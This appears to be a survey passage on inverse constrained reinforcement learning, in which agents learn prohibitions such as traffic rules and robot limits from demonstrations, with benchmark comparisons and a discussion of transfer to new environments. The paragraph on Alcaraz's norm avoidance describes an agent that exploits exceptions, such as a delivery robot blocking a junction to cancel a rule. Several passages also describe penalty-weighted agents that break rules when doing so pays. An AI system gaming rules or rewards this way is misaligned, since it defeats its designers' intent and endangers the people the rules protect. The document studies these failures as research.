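More recordings reduced the share of moves that the learner wrongly prohibited. At the junction with lights, however, the share it wrongly permitted rose at first, because a few extra recordings ruled out the broad early clauses but were too few to establish accurate ones.

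Exceptions can cause errors in both directions. Suppose there are three recordings of drivers in a hurry:

- In recording 1, the light is green, no officer is present, and the driver goes.
- In recording 2, the light is red, no officer is present, and the driver waits.
- In recording 3, the light is red, an officer waves, and the driver goes.

The learner infers from recording 2 that going was forbidden there, since the driver would have saved time by going. What it concludes overall depends on which recordings and predicates it has:

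| Recordings | Predicates | Shortest rule that fits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | go, red, officer | :- go; red | The car ignores the officer |
| 1, 2 and 3 | go, red | None | The car may run any red light |
| 1, 2 and 3 | go, red, officer | :- go; red; not officer | Correct |

The learner in the first row could have expressed the exception, but its demonstrations did not require it. In the second row, the demonstrations included the exception, but the learner's rule class could not express it. To that learner, recordings 2 and 3 are identical except that one driver waits and the other goes, so if it must accept every demonstration, it has to drop the rule about red lights.

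A compromise is to learn soft constraints, as in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022). If drivers crossed on red in one recording out of fifty, a soft constraint could penalize crossing without prohibiting it. But without a predicate for the officer, the penalty would be the same whether or not an officer was waving. The car might hesitate when waved through, and might run an ordinary red light if saving time outweighed the penalty.

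### Letting later rules override earlier ones

Suppose the officer first appears after the learner has settled on "never go on red". By then, step 4 of Baert and colleagues' method has labelled every crossing on red as a negative example. The new recording makes one of those crossings a positive example too, so no set of clauses can fit the examples, and the learner has to start again.

*Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) avoids the restart by making the prohibitions defeasible. Its system also alternates between a policy learner and an ILP program, but the policy learner is a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each action. If the network, as it explores, comes to prefer a move that doesn't appear in any expert recording, the system treats that move as a forbidden example. The ILP program, ACUITY, then looks for a clause that covers it and similar moves. This is weaker evidence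 than a path known to be better than the expert's, because the network may prefer the move by mistake, or the experts may never have needed it.

Symplex then subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it makes a move that a clause forbids. Newer clauses carry larger penalties, so they can override older ones. In the paper's example, a car learns to stay on the road and then receives new expert recordings from a larger map, where a pothole blocks the way. Under a hard constraint it could never pass. Symplex adds this clause:

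invalid(A) :- at(A, B, C), beforePothole(B, C, D), not(go(A, D))

A is a state-action pair, B and C give the car's position, and D is a direction. When the car is in front of the pothole, the clause forbids every move except one in direction D. This makes sense only if D is the direction of the detour, which depends on how the designers defined "beforePothole".

Suppose the older clause has a penalty of 5 and the new one a penalty of 20. Every move in front of the pothole breaks one of the two clauses, and the car leaves the road because 5 is less than 20. The exception exists only in the penalties, so someone who read the clauses without them would conclude that the car had no permitted move.

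The penalties also turn a hard constraint into a soft one. If each move lowers the score by 1, and a single step off the road saves six moves, the car gains by leaving the road even where there is no pothole. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes similar problems with another method that enforces norms through penalties. Designers have to tune the penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent when the norms change, and they have no guarantee that the best-scoring policy breaks the norms as little as possible.

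A user can intervene while Symplex is learning. When ACUITY proposes "stay on the road", the user can reject the clause and direct the search towards clauses that mention potholes. The user can also pick an informative example from a pool of unlabelled ones. Either way, a user who thinks of the exception can add it to the rule before the system learns a version without it.

The published evidence is stronger for ordinary prohibitions than for exceptions. *Symplex* presents the pothole as a case study, without comparison figures. Deane and Ray (2025) report in *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that their approach was more efficient and accurate than existing methods in simulated traffic, but this comparison covers hard constraints.

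Deane's December 2025 thesis, *Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies through environmental exploration and expert interaction*, also tested Symplex on the video game Pacman. Symplex complied with the rules about as well as earlier systems whose designers had written the rules by hand. User input led to more accurate rules sooner, and a formal user study found that this benefit extended to real users.

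### What the designer must already know

In all these systems, people choose the predicates, and that choice affects which rules are short, as the choice of operators did for temporal formulas. Baert and colleagues needed nine clauses to keep cars on the road. Deane and Ray express the same prohibition in one clause because they supplied a predicate that gives the cell where a move ends.

The environments are also small. Deane and Ray's pothole map has 100 cells. Baert and colleagues' method has to go through every state and action, and the thesis describes it as limited to relatively simple environments. For more complex environments, Baert replaces ILP with decision trees.

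Even in a small environment, the learner can't recover an exception that never occurs in the demonstrations. Suppose the designer supplies ten predicates for unusual circumstances, such as "the car is an ambulance", and none of these circumstances occurs at a red light in the demonstrations. Each could be an exception or not, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the rule fit equally well. The shortest version has no exceptions, so it is the strictest, whereas the shortest list of forbidden states is the most permissive. At a red light, a rule that is too strict is usually safer than one that is too permissive, but not when an officer is trying to clear the road for a fire engine.

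In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) notes that finding exceptions by hand may be even harder than writing the norms, and proposes an algorithm that extracts them from data. But an agent that knows the exceptions may exploit the norms, much as some agents exploit flaws in their reward. Alcaraz calls this danger norm avoidance. The thesis's tests include cases in which the agent itself creates the situation that cancels the norm. For example, a delivery robot might block a junction until an officer arrives to direct traffic. If recorded drivers never try this, a learner can't tell from the recordings whether the exception still applies to someone who created the situation.

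## What can a neural cost function recover?

The rule classes so far require the designer to know roughly what kind of rule to expect, such as a box, an order of events or a prohibition with an exception. A neural network requires less foresight. It takes the numbers that describe a state and an action and returns a score, and a large enough network can approximate almost any arrangement of forbidden states. The designer still chooses the inputs, and a network that scores each step separately has no memory, so it can't express "avoid blue until green". But the class excludes so little that a great many networks fit the same demonstrations, and which one the learner returns depends largely on the training procedure.

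### A network that outputs permission

In 2021, Anwar and colleagues adapted Scobee and Sastry's likelihood to train a neural network. The network's output, ζ(s, a), estimates the probability that action a is allowed in state s. The value for a whole trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product over its steps, so a single forbidden step brings it close to 0. Many steps with values slightly below 1 also lower the product. For example, a hundred steps at 0.99 each give 0.37.

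Scobee and Sastry could test candidate prohibitions one by one, which is impossible when states are continuous. Anwar and colleagues instead adjust the network's weights in the direction that makes the demonstrations more likely:

gradient = average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the expert's trajectories − average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the learner's trajectories

The learner's trajectories come from a policy that maximises reward under the current constraint, as in the basic ICRL loop. The first term raises permission where the expert goes, and the second lowers it where the learner goes. The terms cancel where the expert and the learner go equally often.

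Suppose the learner is given only trip A on the small grid and already assigns (2,2) a low permission. Its policy then splits its trips between the equally short detours through columns 1 and 3, but the expert's recorded trip uses column 1. The gradient therefore lowers the permission for column 3, although the true rule allows it. With lists, Scobee and Sastry found the same drift towards forbidding everything unvisited.

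To counter it, Anwar and colleagues add a sparsity term to the quantity that training maximises:

R = −δ Σ (1 − ζ(τ)), summed over the expert's and the learner's trajectories

A network's score drops as it forbids more, and the constant δ sets the size of this penalty. Like the preference for the shortest list, the penalty adds no evidence. If δ is too small, column 3 may stay forbidden, and if it is too large, the network may drop a real prohibition for which the evidence is weak.

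Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, whose state consists of 113 numbers. Both move backwards more easily than forwards, so the researchers forbade every position below −3. Agents trained with the learned constraint matched the expert, as did agents trained with an alternative network, adapted from a method that imitates experts by learning to distinguish their behaviour from the learner's.

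The difference appeared when the researchers gave the constraints learned from the Ant to a simple point robot and to an Ant with two disabled legs. With the new method's constraint, both agents again matched the expert. With the rival method's constraint, they never broke the rule, but they earned less reward than an agent given no constraint, even though that agent's runs ended as soon as it broke the rule. The rival constraint apparently ruled out far too much. Both methods used a neural network, so the rule class doesn't explain the gap.

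### Limits that hold on average

When actions have uncertain effects, even a careful expert may sometimes break a limit, and a hard constraint would then contradict the demonstrations. In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) use neural networks to learn soft constraints instead.

Doubling both the cost function and its threshold leaves a rule unchanged, so they fix the threshold ε in advance and learn only the cost. Their procedure repeats two steps:

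1. Find the policy that earns the most reward while its average total cost is at most ε, and add it to a collection.
2. Change the cost function so that the cheapest policy in the collection costs as much as possible, while the expert's average cost stays at or below ε.

They prove that, if only one policy earns the expert's reward, this procedure ends with a policy that produces the same trajectories as the expert. It does so by giving every other policy too high a cost, so the theorem leaves open whether the cost function is right. The practical version lacks this guarantee because it replaces the lowest-cost policy in step 2 with a weighted mixture of the whole collection.

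The learned constraints were nonetheless fairly accurate in tests on two grids and two versions of a pole-balancing task. Their mean squared error was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the method of Anwar and colleagues. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that the older method may need separate tuning for each constraint, and that Anwar and colleagues had shown it to work only on simple constraints.

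### Several tasks under one rule

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) reduce the ambiguity by using demonstrations from multiple tasks. They treat the problem as a game between two players. The first trains a policy to earn as much reward as the expert without incurring more cost. The second chooses the cost function that penalizes this policy most relative to the expert. With a single task, the second player can do well by forbidding every state the expert did not visit, because a policy with some randomness visits all of them occasionally.

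In the multi-task version, experts pursue different rewards under the same rule, and a single cost function has to fit them all. A state that one expert had no reason to enter may lie on another's best route. This is how trip C settled the doubts about column 3 on the small grid.

How many tasks does a learner need? To identify the true cost function exactly, up to its scale, Kim and colleagues require as many distinct optimal experts as there are pairs of states and actions. The constraint must have held each expert back, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. The small grid has 15 cells and four moves, so it would take 60 experts. They consider this too much to ask, and prove a weaker result for tasks drawn at random. For a finite rule class F, trajectories of length T, a tolerance e and a probability p of failure, it is enough for the number of tasks K to be of the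 order of

log(|F| / p) · (2T)² / e²

The learner can then find a constraint under which its policies are about as safe and as well rewarded as the experts, on average over new tasks. The number of tasks required grows with the logarithm of the class size. Ignoring p, the 32,768 lists of cells on the small grid require 2.3 times as many tasks as the 90 rectangles.

Kim and colleagues also show that a learner with a narrow class can recover a limit from a single task. They gave a simulated ant either a speed limit of 0.75 or a straight boundary it could not cross, and let the learner consider only linear functions of the relevant quantity. In both cases the learned limit converged to the true one. When they added noise to the expert's actions, the learner no longer recovered the limits exactly, but its policies were as safe as the expert and earned more reward.

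The maze experiment used a deep network on a map of 100 cells, 36 of them walls. A network trained on one task found every wall but added 15 that did not exist, enough to block more than half of the ten tasks. Training a separate network for each task and averaging the results produced 16 false walls. Marking a cell as a wall if any of the ten networks did produced 33. A single network trained on all ten tasks together matched the map in every cell. The network could represent the correct maze, so the false walls came from learning each task in isolation.

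### The 2022 benchmark

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues varies the training objective but holds the rule class nearly constant, with four methods using networks of the same size and the same demonstrations. The "maximum entropy" method comes from Anwar and colleagues. The "classifier" learns to separate the expert's trajectories from the learner's, and the "adversarial" method also turns the result into a penalty on the reward. The "variational" method, introduced in the benchmark, learns a distribution over how permissible each action is. The table gives the share of test runs in which the resulting policy broke the true rule. The highway tasks use recordings of German traffic, and the true rule is either a top speed of 40 metres per second or a minimum gap of 20 metres.

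| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Pendulum | Walker | Swimmer | Highway speed | Highway gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 42% | 14% | 19% |
| Classifier | 47% | 0% | 58% | 0% | 84% | 33% | 33% |
| Maximum entropy | 40% | 0% | 73% | 19% | 88% | 31% | 41% |
| Variational | 0% | 2% | 39% | 7% | 59% | 24% | 31% |

No method is consistently best, and a low violation rate can be misleading. The adversarial method never broke the rule with the Walker, a two-legged robot, but it collected only 28 units of reward, compared with 127 for the maximum entropy method. On the highway, its car often left the road.

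Liu and colleagues used four small grid maps to inspect the recovered constraints directly. Three of the four methods learned policies that closely matched the expert's, but the constraints they recovered differed greatly from the true ones and usually forbade too much. The maximum entropy and variational methods both penalise large constraints, but the penalty had little effect. Matching the expert's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the network has found the rule.

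The researchers also corrupted the HalfCheetah demonstrations so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories broke the rule. The learned policies broke the rule more often as the corruption increased. The maximum entropy method tolerated corruption best at lower levels, but its performance dropped sharply at 80%. Moderate noise in the robots' movements sometimes reduced violations because it led two of the methods to learn stricter constraints.

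### Choosing how cautious to be

A network may learn a constraint that is too strict or too loose, and a user may want some control over which. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user set a confidence level and aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

The network describes its uncertainty about a trajectory's permission with a Beta distribution, which is a standard choice for numbers between 0 and 1. If its output is equivalent to eight pieces of evidence that the trajectory is allowed and none that it isn't, the average permission is 0.9. At 90% confidence, the learner instead uses 0.77, the value that the true permission exceeds with 90% probability. With 98 pieces of evidence for permission and none against, the average is 0.99 and the cautious value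 is 0.98, so more data makes the constraint less restrictive.

The user can also check this way whether there are enough demonstrations. If the best policy under the cautious constraint earns less reward than the user needs, the user can collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence. On the Walker, at 80% confidence, going from 100 to 300 trajectories raised the reward while violations at the end of training stayed below 20%. At 70% confidence, violations fell below 30% on every simulated robot except the pendulum.

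Those violation rates fit the chosen confidence levels, but the confidence level concerns whether the constraint is strict enough, while the violation rate is the share of runs with a violation. A constraint that is slightly too loose could lead to a violation in every run, or in none.

### One unknown number

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested both a narrow rule class and a neural one, so their experiments are the most useful for separating the effects of rule class from those of training objective. In the narrow case, the learner is given the form of the rule and must find one number. It fits a model of the robot's motion to a single expert trajectory, then searches for the number that comes closest to satisfying the KKT conditions.

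They compared it with ICSDICE on two robots. ICSDICE is an earlier method that learns from fixed recordings and bases its estimate on how often different kinds of behaviour visit each state. Both methods had to find the same single number.

| Robot | Unknown number | True value | KKT method | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Squared radius of an obstacle | 0.04 | 0.0484 | not tested |
| Quadcopter | Squared radius of an obstacle | 64 | 64 | not tested |
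| HalfCheetah | Lowest permitted position | −3.0 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| Ant | Lowest permitted position | −3.0 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

On HalfCheetah, the KKT method recovered the constraint almost exactly, while ICSDICE forbade 1.77 units of permitted ground. Both methods used the same rule class, so that can't explain the difference. Their different objectives may explain only part of it, because ICSDICE also learned from a set of less successful trajectories.

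On the Ant, ICSDICE would let the robot go about one unit past the limit, while the KKT method would stop it about one unit early. Zhang and colleagues attribute their own error to demonstrations that satisfied the KKT conditions less well. The learned limit has to permit every recorded state, so the recorded ant can't have gone below −2.05. It is hard to distinguish an expert that stops short of a boundary from one whose boundary is closer.

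### Training a network on safe data alone

When the form of the rule is unknown, Zhang and colleagues use a network ĉ(x, u), which is positive if it forbids action u in state x. They train it with a combination of two losses that they call Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT).

The first is a KKT-informed loss, which applies to the expert's own steps. It adds up four penalties:

- The stationarity penalty is large where a small change would have raised the reward and neither the constraint nor the robot's dynamics stood in the way.
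- The feasibility penalty is large where the network forbids something the expert did.
- The slackness penalty is large where the constraint pushes back on the expert away from its boundary.
- The activity penalty, proportional to |ĉ|, keeps the network from placing all of the expert's steps far inside the permitted region.

These terms only approximate the exact KKT conditions, which link each step of a trajectory to the next. When Zhang and colleagues tried to train a network on the exact conditions, the calculation failed on two robots and the reward collapsed on the others. They therefore treat each step separately, so their method loses the guarantees of the exact conditions.

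Since the first loss covers only safe steps, the network also needs examples of forbidden behaviour. CF-KKT generates these in five steps:

1. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration.
2. Change the expert's actions at random, in 64 different ways.
3. Use the learned model of the motion to predict where each version leads.
4. Add up the predicted reward, plus an estimate of what the robot could still earn from its final position.
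5. Keep the versions that score higher than the expert's own actions, and train the network to give each of them an average ĉ above a positive margin.

Without the estimate in step 4, a driver who speeds into a dead end would seem to have done better than the expert over the first 24 steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert is globally optimal and all the predictions are exact, every version they keep must break the rule somewhere, as must any better path that an expert refuses.

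The proof shows that the path contains at least one violation, but step 5 raises the average over the whole path. On the small grid, the better path for trip A passes through (2,1), (2,2) and (2,3), and only (2,2) is forbidden. The second loss would raise the scores of all three cells, and the first loss would then have to bring the two safe ones back down. This mattered little in the researchers' robot tests, where 92% to 100% of the versions they kept broke the true rule and 75% to 100% of the states on those versions were forbidden.

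### The maze results

In four simulated mazes, CF-KKT learned from about 30,000 safe transitions, each a single step from one state to the next. ICSDICE and SMODICE, an imitation method that the researchers adapted to output a constraint, received 7,000 more transitions, which could include violations. The researchers scored each network by dividing the area where the predicted and true unsafe regions overlap by the total area the two regions cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

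CF-KKT averaged 0.707, ICSDICE 0.425 and SMODICE 0.379. The largest gain was for a disc-shaped obstacle, where CF-KKT scored 0.815 and ICSDICE 0.428.

These scores do not test where the networks put the boundary. The methods' outputs are on different scales, so Zhang and colleagues marked the highest-scoring 15% of the map as unsafe for every method. A network that forbids almost everything therefore has the same share of the map marked unsafe as one that forbids almost nothing, which hides the most common error in the 2022 benchmark. The fixed share also caps the score. If the true obstacle covers 10% of a map, even a network that ranks every point correctly scores only 0.67.

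In a second test, a planner found routes through the regions that each constraint allowed. The robot spent 4% to 9% of its time-steps inside the true obstacles with CF-KKT, compared with 14% to 21% with ICSDICE. Even with the true map, it spent up to 6% there because its controller cut corners along its route.

### Violations on five robots

The next tests used five simulated robots whose states consisted of 11 to 27 numbers. CF-KKT learned the constraints from 50,000 expert transitions, and the other methods had another 200,000 from less successful behaviour. The table gives the average number of steps that violated the constraints per 1,000-step run, over ten repetitions.

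| Robot and true limit | CF-KKT | ICSDICE | SMODICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 2.8 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 15.3 | 82.3 | 124.2 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 17.6 | 110.6 | 82.9 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 54.3 | 83.0 | 313.1 |
| Walker, forward speed | 74.3 | 170.1 | 37.6 |

CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on every robot. SMODICE had even fewer on the Walker, but with much less reward. The results varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 48.9 for CF-KKT on HalfCheetah.

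CF-KKT learned its constraints from safe data alone, but every method in this test trained its policy on the larger set of recordings, many of which contained rule violations. Each method first removed the transitions that its constraint rejected.

The method also depends on an accurate reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a network trained to predict it, violations on HalfCheetah rose from 54.3 to 133.5. Also training the network to match the reward's slope reduced them to 51.1, but someone who can supply the true slope already knows the reward fairly well. For the Ant's joint speeds, violations were still 67.0 with slope training, compared with 15.3 with the known reward.

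### Same network, different losses

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the network fixed and removed parts of the loss, then measured the share of the less successful transitions that each version permitted. The last column shows how well the full version ranked states, measured as the probability that it gives a forbidden state a higher score than a permitted one (guessing would give 0.5).

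| Robot and true limit | Truly permitted | Better-paying paths only | KKT-informed loss only | Both | Ranking, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% | 0.83 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% | 0.62 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% | 0.60 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% | 0.99 |
| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% | 0.71 |

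With the same rule class and the same demonstrations, the learner could end up forbidding everything or permitting 99%. Training on the higher-reward paths alone ranked states well, with an average of 0.78, but nothing limited how much the network forbade. On HalfCheetah and the Walker, the resulting policies had no violations but got almost no reward. The KKT-informed loss alone was usually too permissive. It ranked states very well on HalfCheetah, but on the other four tests it did no better on average than guessing. When its stationarity and slackness penalties were removed and the higher-reward paths were kept, the network permitted between 1% and 15%, so training it to treat the expert's steps as safe was not enough to set the boundary correctly.

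The full method forbade too much on all five robots. Its violation counts are also a poor guide to how well it recovered each rule. It ranked states almost perfectly on HalfCheetah and still had 54 violations per run, whereas for the Ant's joint speeds it ranked them only a little better than chance and had 15. (The next section takes up what such a network represents once the dynamics change.)

### What a narrower class adds

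HalfCheetah had the same true rule in both parts of the study, so comparing them gives some idea of how the choice of rule class affects recovery. When the rule had only one unknown number, the learner needed a single trajectory and missed the boundary by 0.02. The neural network learned from 50 trajectories and ranked states almost perfectly, but it permitted only 36% of transitions, while the true rule permitted 51%. It must therefore have rejected at least 29% of the transitions that the true rule permitted.

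The narrow class helps because its boundary can't vary from place to place, so the whole rule is fixed once the expert touches the limit anywhere. A network's scores at the expert's states restrict its scores elsewhere much less. The position of its boundary therefore depends on the margin and the penalty weights, some of which Zhang and colleagues had to set separately for different environments.

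The comparison is imperfect because the narrow learner used KKT conditions for the whole trajectory, while the network used the step-by-step approximation. The narrow learner also started with the information that the rule was a limit on horizontal position, whereas the network received all 18 numbers in the robot's state and had to learn which mattered.

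## Does a learned prohibition still hold in a new environment?

People usually want to apply a learned prohibition in a new setting, such as one with a different goal, map or vehicle. Two rules that explain the same demonstrations equally well can lead to different behaviour there.

The survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates this with two paths. One passes through a state sᶜ and earns a reward of 10. The other avoids sᶜ and earns 9, and the expert always takes it. A learner that knows these rewards can explain the expert's choice by either a ban on sᶜ or a penalty of 1 + η for visiting it, where η is any positive number. The penalty also explains the choice because it reduces the first path's value to 9 − η, which is less than 9.

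In a new environment, the first path still earns 10 but the second earns only 9 − 2η. An agent that obeys the ban still takes the second path. An agent with the penalty values the first path at 9 − η and the second at 9 − 2η, so it goes through sᶜ. If η is 0.5, for example, these values are 8.5 and 8.

The demonstrations show only that the penalty must be greater than 1. A penalty of 1,000 would fit just as well and would withstand much larger changes in the rewards, but the data give no reason to choose it.

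### Does a constraint need its own learning method?

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ordinary reward inference is enough to learn constraints. They start from the game formulated by Kim and colleagues, which nests three problems. The learner looks for a cost function c, a multiplier λ that sets how heavily cost counts against reward, and a policy π. If J(π, f) is the average total of f under policy π, and π_E is the expert's policy, the problem is

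max over c, max over λ > 0, min over π of [ J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc) ]

The cost c and the multiplier λ appear only as the product λc. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the learner can drop λ and search for the product directly if the class of cost functions is a convex cone. Here, that means multiplying any function in the class by a non-negative number gives another function in the class. If rewards and costs are also linear in a fixed set of features, constraint inference is a case of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

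The theorem therefore applies only to some rule classes. It covers neural networks with unbounded outputs, but not lists of forbidden states that give each state a cost of 0 or 1, because doubling a cost of 1 gives a function outside the class. It also doesn't cover networks that output a probability of permission, such as the one Anwar and colleagues used.

The experiments used the five simulated robots from the 2022 benchmark. A basic version of IRL broke the rules less often than the benchmark's maximum entropy method and usually earned more reward before the first violation. Hugessen and colleagues then added three modifications. The most useful was a penalty on any cost assigned to the expert's own states. The modified version earned significantly more reward than the maximum entropy method on all four summary statistics and had significantly fewer violations on three of them.

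The comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the multiplier, because the two methods also used different algorithms to train their policies. Results varied widely between runs, and on two of the five robots the methods' confidence intervals overlapped for both reward and violations. The robots also stayed in the environments where they had learned, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether learned prohibitions hold in new ones.

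Hugessen and colleagues argue that nothing is lost in transfer. The function that IRL returns equals the constraint's cost function up to a multiplicative constant, so a designer can take that function out of the reward, impose it as a constraint in the new task, and let the agent find a new multiplier.

### What a transferred penalty loses

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare learning a constraint with learning a correction to the reward, which they call inverse reward correction. The correction is a term Δr, like the penalty of 1 + η, that makes the expert's policy optimal for r + Δr.

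They find that the correction takes fewer samples to learn than the constraint. Their upper bound on the samples a constraint learner needs is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, that is a factor of 100. The extra samples go towards estimating each action's reward advantage, which is how much more reward the agent would earn by taking that action once and then following the expert's policy. The learner needs this estimate because an action that has a positive advantage, but that the expert never takes, must break the rule.

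In return, a hard constraint guarantees that some prohibitions still hold in a new environment. Yue and colleagues prove that every cost function consistent with the expert's behaviour in the old environment will keep an agent in the new one from taking certain state-action pairs. These are the pairs that have a positive advantage over the expert's behaviour in both environments, and so break the rule in both.

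However, G may be small or empty. Suppose a learner on the small grid sees only trip A, from which it can infer that (2,2) is forbidden. If its new task is trip B, the violation that would shorten the trip is moving into (4,2), which would not have shortened trip A. No violation shortens both trips, so the guarantee does not cover (4,2), and the learner may enter it.

Even within G, a reward correction has no such guarantee. Yue and colleagues show that it fails, roughly, if the new environment raises the long-term value of a forbidden action, relative to the permitted ones, by more than the margin the correction created. A change in either the rewards or the dynamics can do this.

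The guarantee for hard constraints doesn't extend to soft constraints, because a soft constraint lets an agent visit any state if it does so late or rarely enough. Yue and colleagues still prefer a cost function for soft constraints, because it stays the same when the reward changes.

A constraint can also be safe but useless. Forbidding everything the expert did not do would satisfy the safety guarantee, so the paper also bounds how much performance an agent can lose by using the learned costs in the new environment. The bound has the form

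loss ≤ (2/k) · max( d² sin²θ / 2, 2e/σ )

Here d measures the error in the learned cost function, the angle θ measures how much the old and new dynamics differ, and e bounds the loss with the new rewards but the old dynamics. The constants k and σ describe how regular the problem is. If the dynamics do not change, θ is 0 and the first term vanishes. The theorem assumes that the true constraint is the same in both environments and that agents visit every permitted state with at least some minimum probability.

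The main experiments used four 7-by-7 grids. In the original environments, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and the agent moved at random 5% of the time. In the new environments, the reward was 2, 7, 7 or 15, depending on the grid, and the agent moved at random 10% of the time. Reward corrections were faster to learn but produced unsafe policies in the new environments. With learned constraints, the agents' costs fell to zero and their rewards approached the expert's.

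The change in rewards was much larger than the change in dynamics, and a penalty learned when the goal was worth 1 was unlikely to hold when it was worth 15. The tests confirm the weakness shown in the two-path example, but they don't refute the proposal by Hugessen and colleagues to reuse the learned function as a constraint instead of leaving it in the reward. The two papers differ less in how they learn the function than in how they use it afterwards.

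For a hard constraint, the designer can in principle convert the penalty by banning every state where it is positive. But a network rarely outputs exactly zero, so in practice the designer has to choose a cut-off. For a soft constraint, the designer also needs the original multiplier to set the threshold. Liu and colleagues point out that finding the multiplier amounts to solving the original constrained problem, which may be no easier than learning the constraint directly.

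### Rewards that fit only one environment

The conversion also assumes that the learned penalties fall on the states that are actually forbidden, but a reward can explain the expert's behaviour perfectly without having this property. One way to change a reward without changing the best policy is potential shaping:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + h(s) − γ E[ h(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and h can assign any number to each state. Suppose h is 10 at a depot and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. Entering the depot then lowers the reward by 9, and leaving it on the next move raises the reward by 10, which is worth 9 at the time of entry. The two changes cancel out, so the agent behaves as before.

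They no longer cancel if the depot's door starts to jam half the time. The agent still pays 9 for each attempt to enter, but on average it gets back only 4.5. It may therefore avoid the depot, although neither the true reward nor the rule gives it any reason to. A designer who turned the learned penalties into bans would prohibit entering the depot altogether. (Hugessen and colleagues reduce this risk by discouraging negative costs, such as the payment for leaving, and by keeping costs on the expert's own states close to zero.)

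Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when a learned reward avoids this problem. In their setting, the learner knows the constraints and must find the reward, the reverse of constraint inference. But the results also apply to a learner that encodes a constraint in a reward. They assume the expert's policy includes some randomness, which makes the best policy unique.

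A learned reward is guaranteed to work for all small changes in the dynamics, and for any constraint thresholds, only if the demonstrations determine the true reward up to an added constant. If the class contains every possible reward, with a separate number for each state and action, demonstrations cannot determine the reward this precisely in an environment with more than one state, because shaped versions of the true reward always also fit the demonstrations.

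A narrower class can solve the problem. Suppose every reward in the class is a weighted sum of features, which form the columns of a matrix Φ. Let Ξ be the matrix whose columns span all the shaping terms under the training dynamics, together with the costs of the known constraints. The demonstrations determine the reward exactly if

rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. The condition means that zero is the only reward in the class that can be built from shaping terms and constraint costs. Adding any nonzero combination of them to the true reward therefore produces a reward outside the class. A designer can check the condition before collecting any demonstrations, but only if they know the dynamics and the constraints.

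The experiment used a 36-cell grid in which the expert's reward came from two cells and limits applied to two rectangular areas. One reward class allowed rewards only in the 20 border cells, which satisfies the rank condition. The other allowed rewards in any cell, which violates the condition, partly because such rewards can have the same effect as a penalty for entering a restricted area. The table shows how far the resulting behaviour was from the expert's, measured as the total difference in how often each action occurred in each state, with a maximum of 2.

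| Learner | Cells that may have a reward | Same limits as in training | Limits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the constraints | Border only | 0.00000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Knows the constraints | All | 0.000002 | 0.02 |
| Ignores the constraints | Border only | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Ignores the constraints | All | 0.009 | 0.28 |

The learner in the last row comes closest to learning a prohibition as a penalty. It imitated the expert well under the original limits but had the largest error of all once the limits were removed, because its reward had to account for the restricted areas as well as the goals. The test changed only the limits, so it doesn't check the part of the theorem about new dynamics. The learner also received the expert's exact visiting frequencies, which no finite set of recordings provides.

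### Failure and the point of no return

A ban still holds when the reward changes, and the survey's example treats it as independent of the dynamics too. An agent that obeys the ban will avoid sᶜ under any dynamics, but an expert's reason for avoiding sᶜ may have depended on the dynamics in the expert's own environment.

Control theorists distinguish the failure set, the states where failure has already happened, from the backward reachable tube. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the tube as the states from which a system will enter the failure set within a given time under the worst disturbance, whatever the controller does. A system can therefore satisfy a constraint now and be certain to break it later, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out.

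A vehicle driving straight at a wall, with no room to steer, needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, where v is its speed and b is its maximum braking rate. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres, and a lorry that brakes at half that rate needs 50 metres. The failure set is the wall for both vehicles, but a position 40 metres from the wall at that speed is outside the car's tube and inside the lorry's, because the lorry can no longer stop in time.

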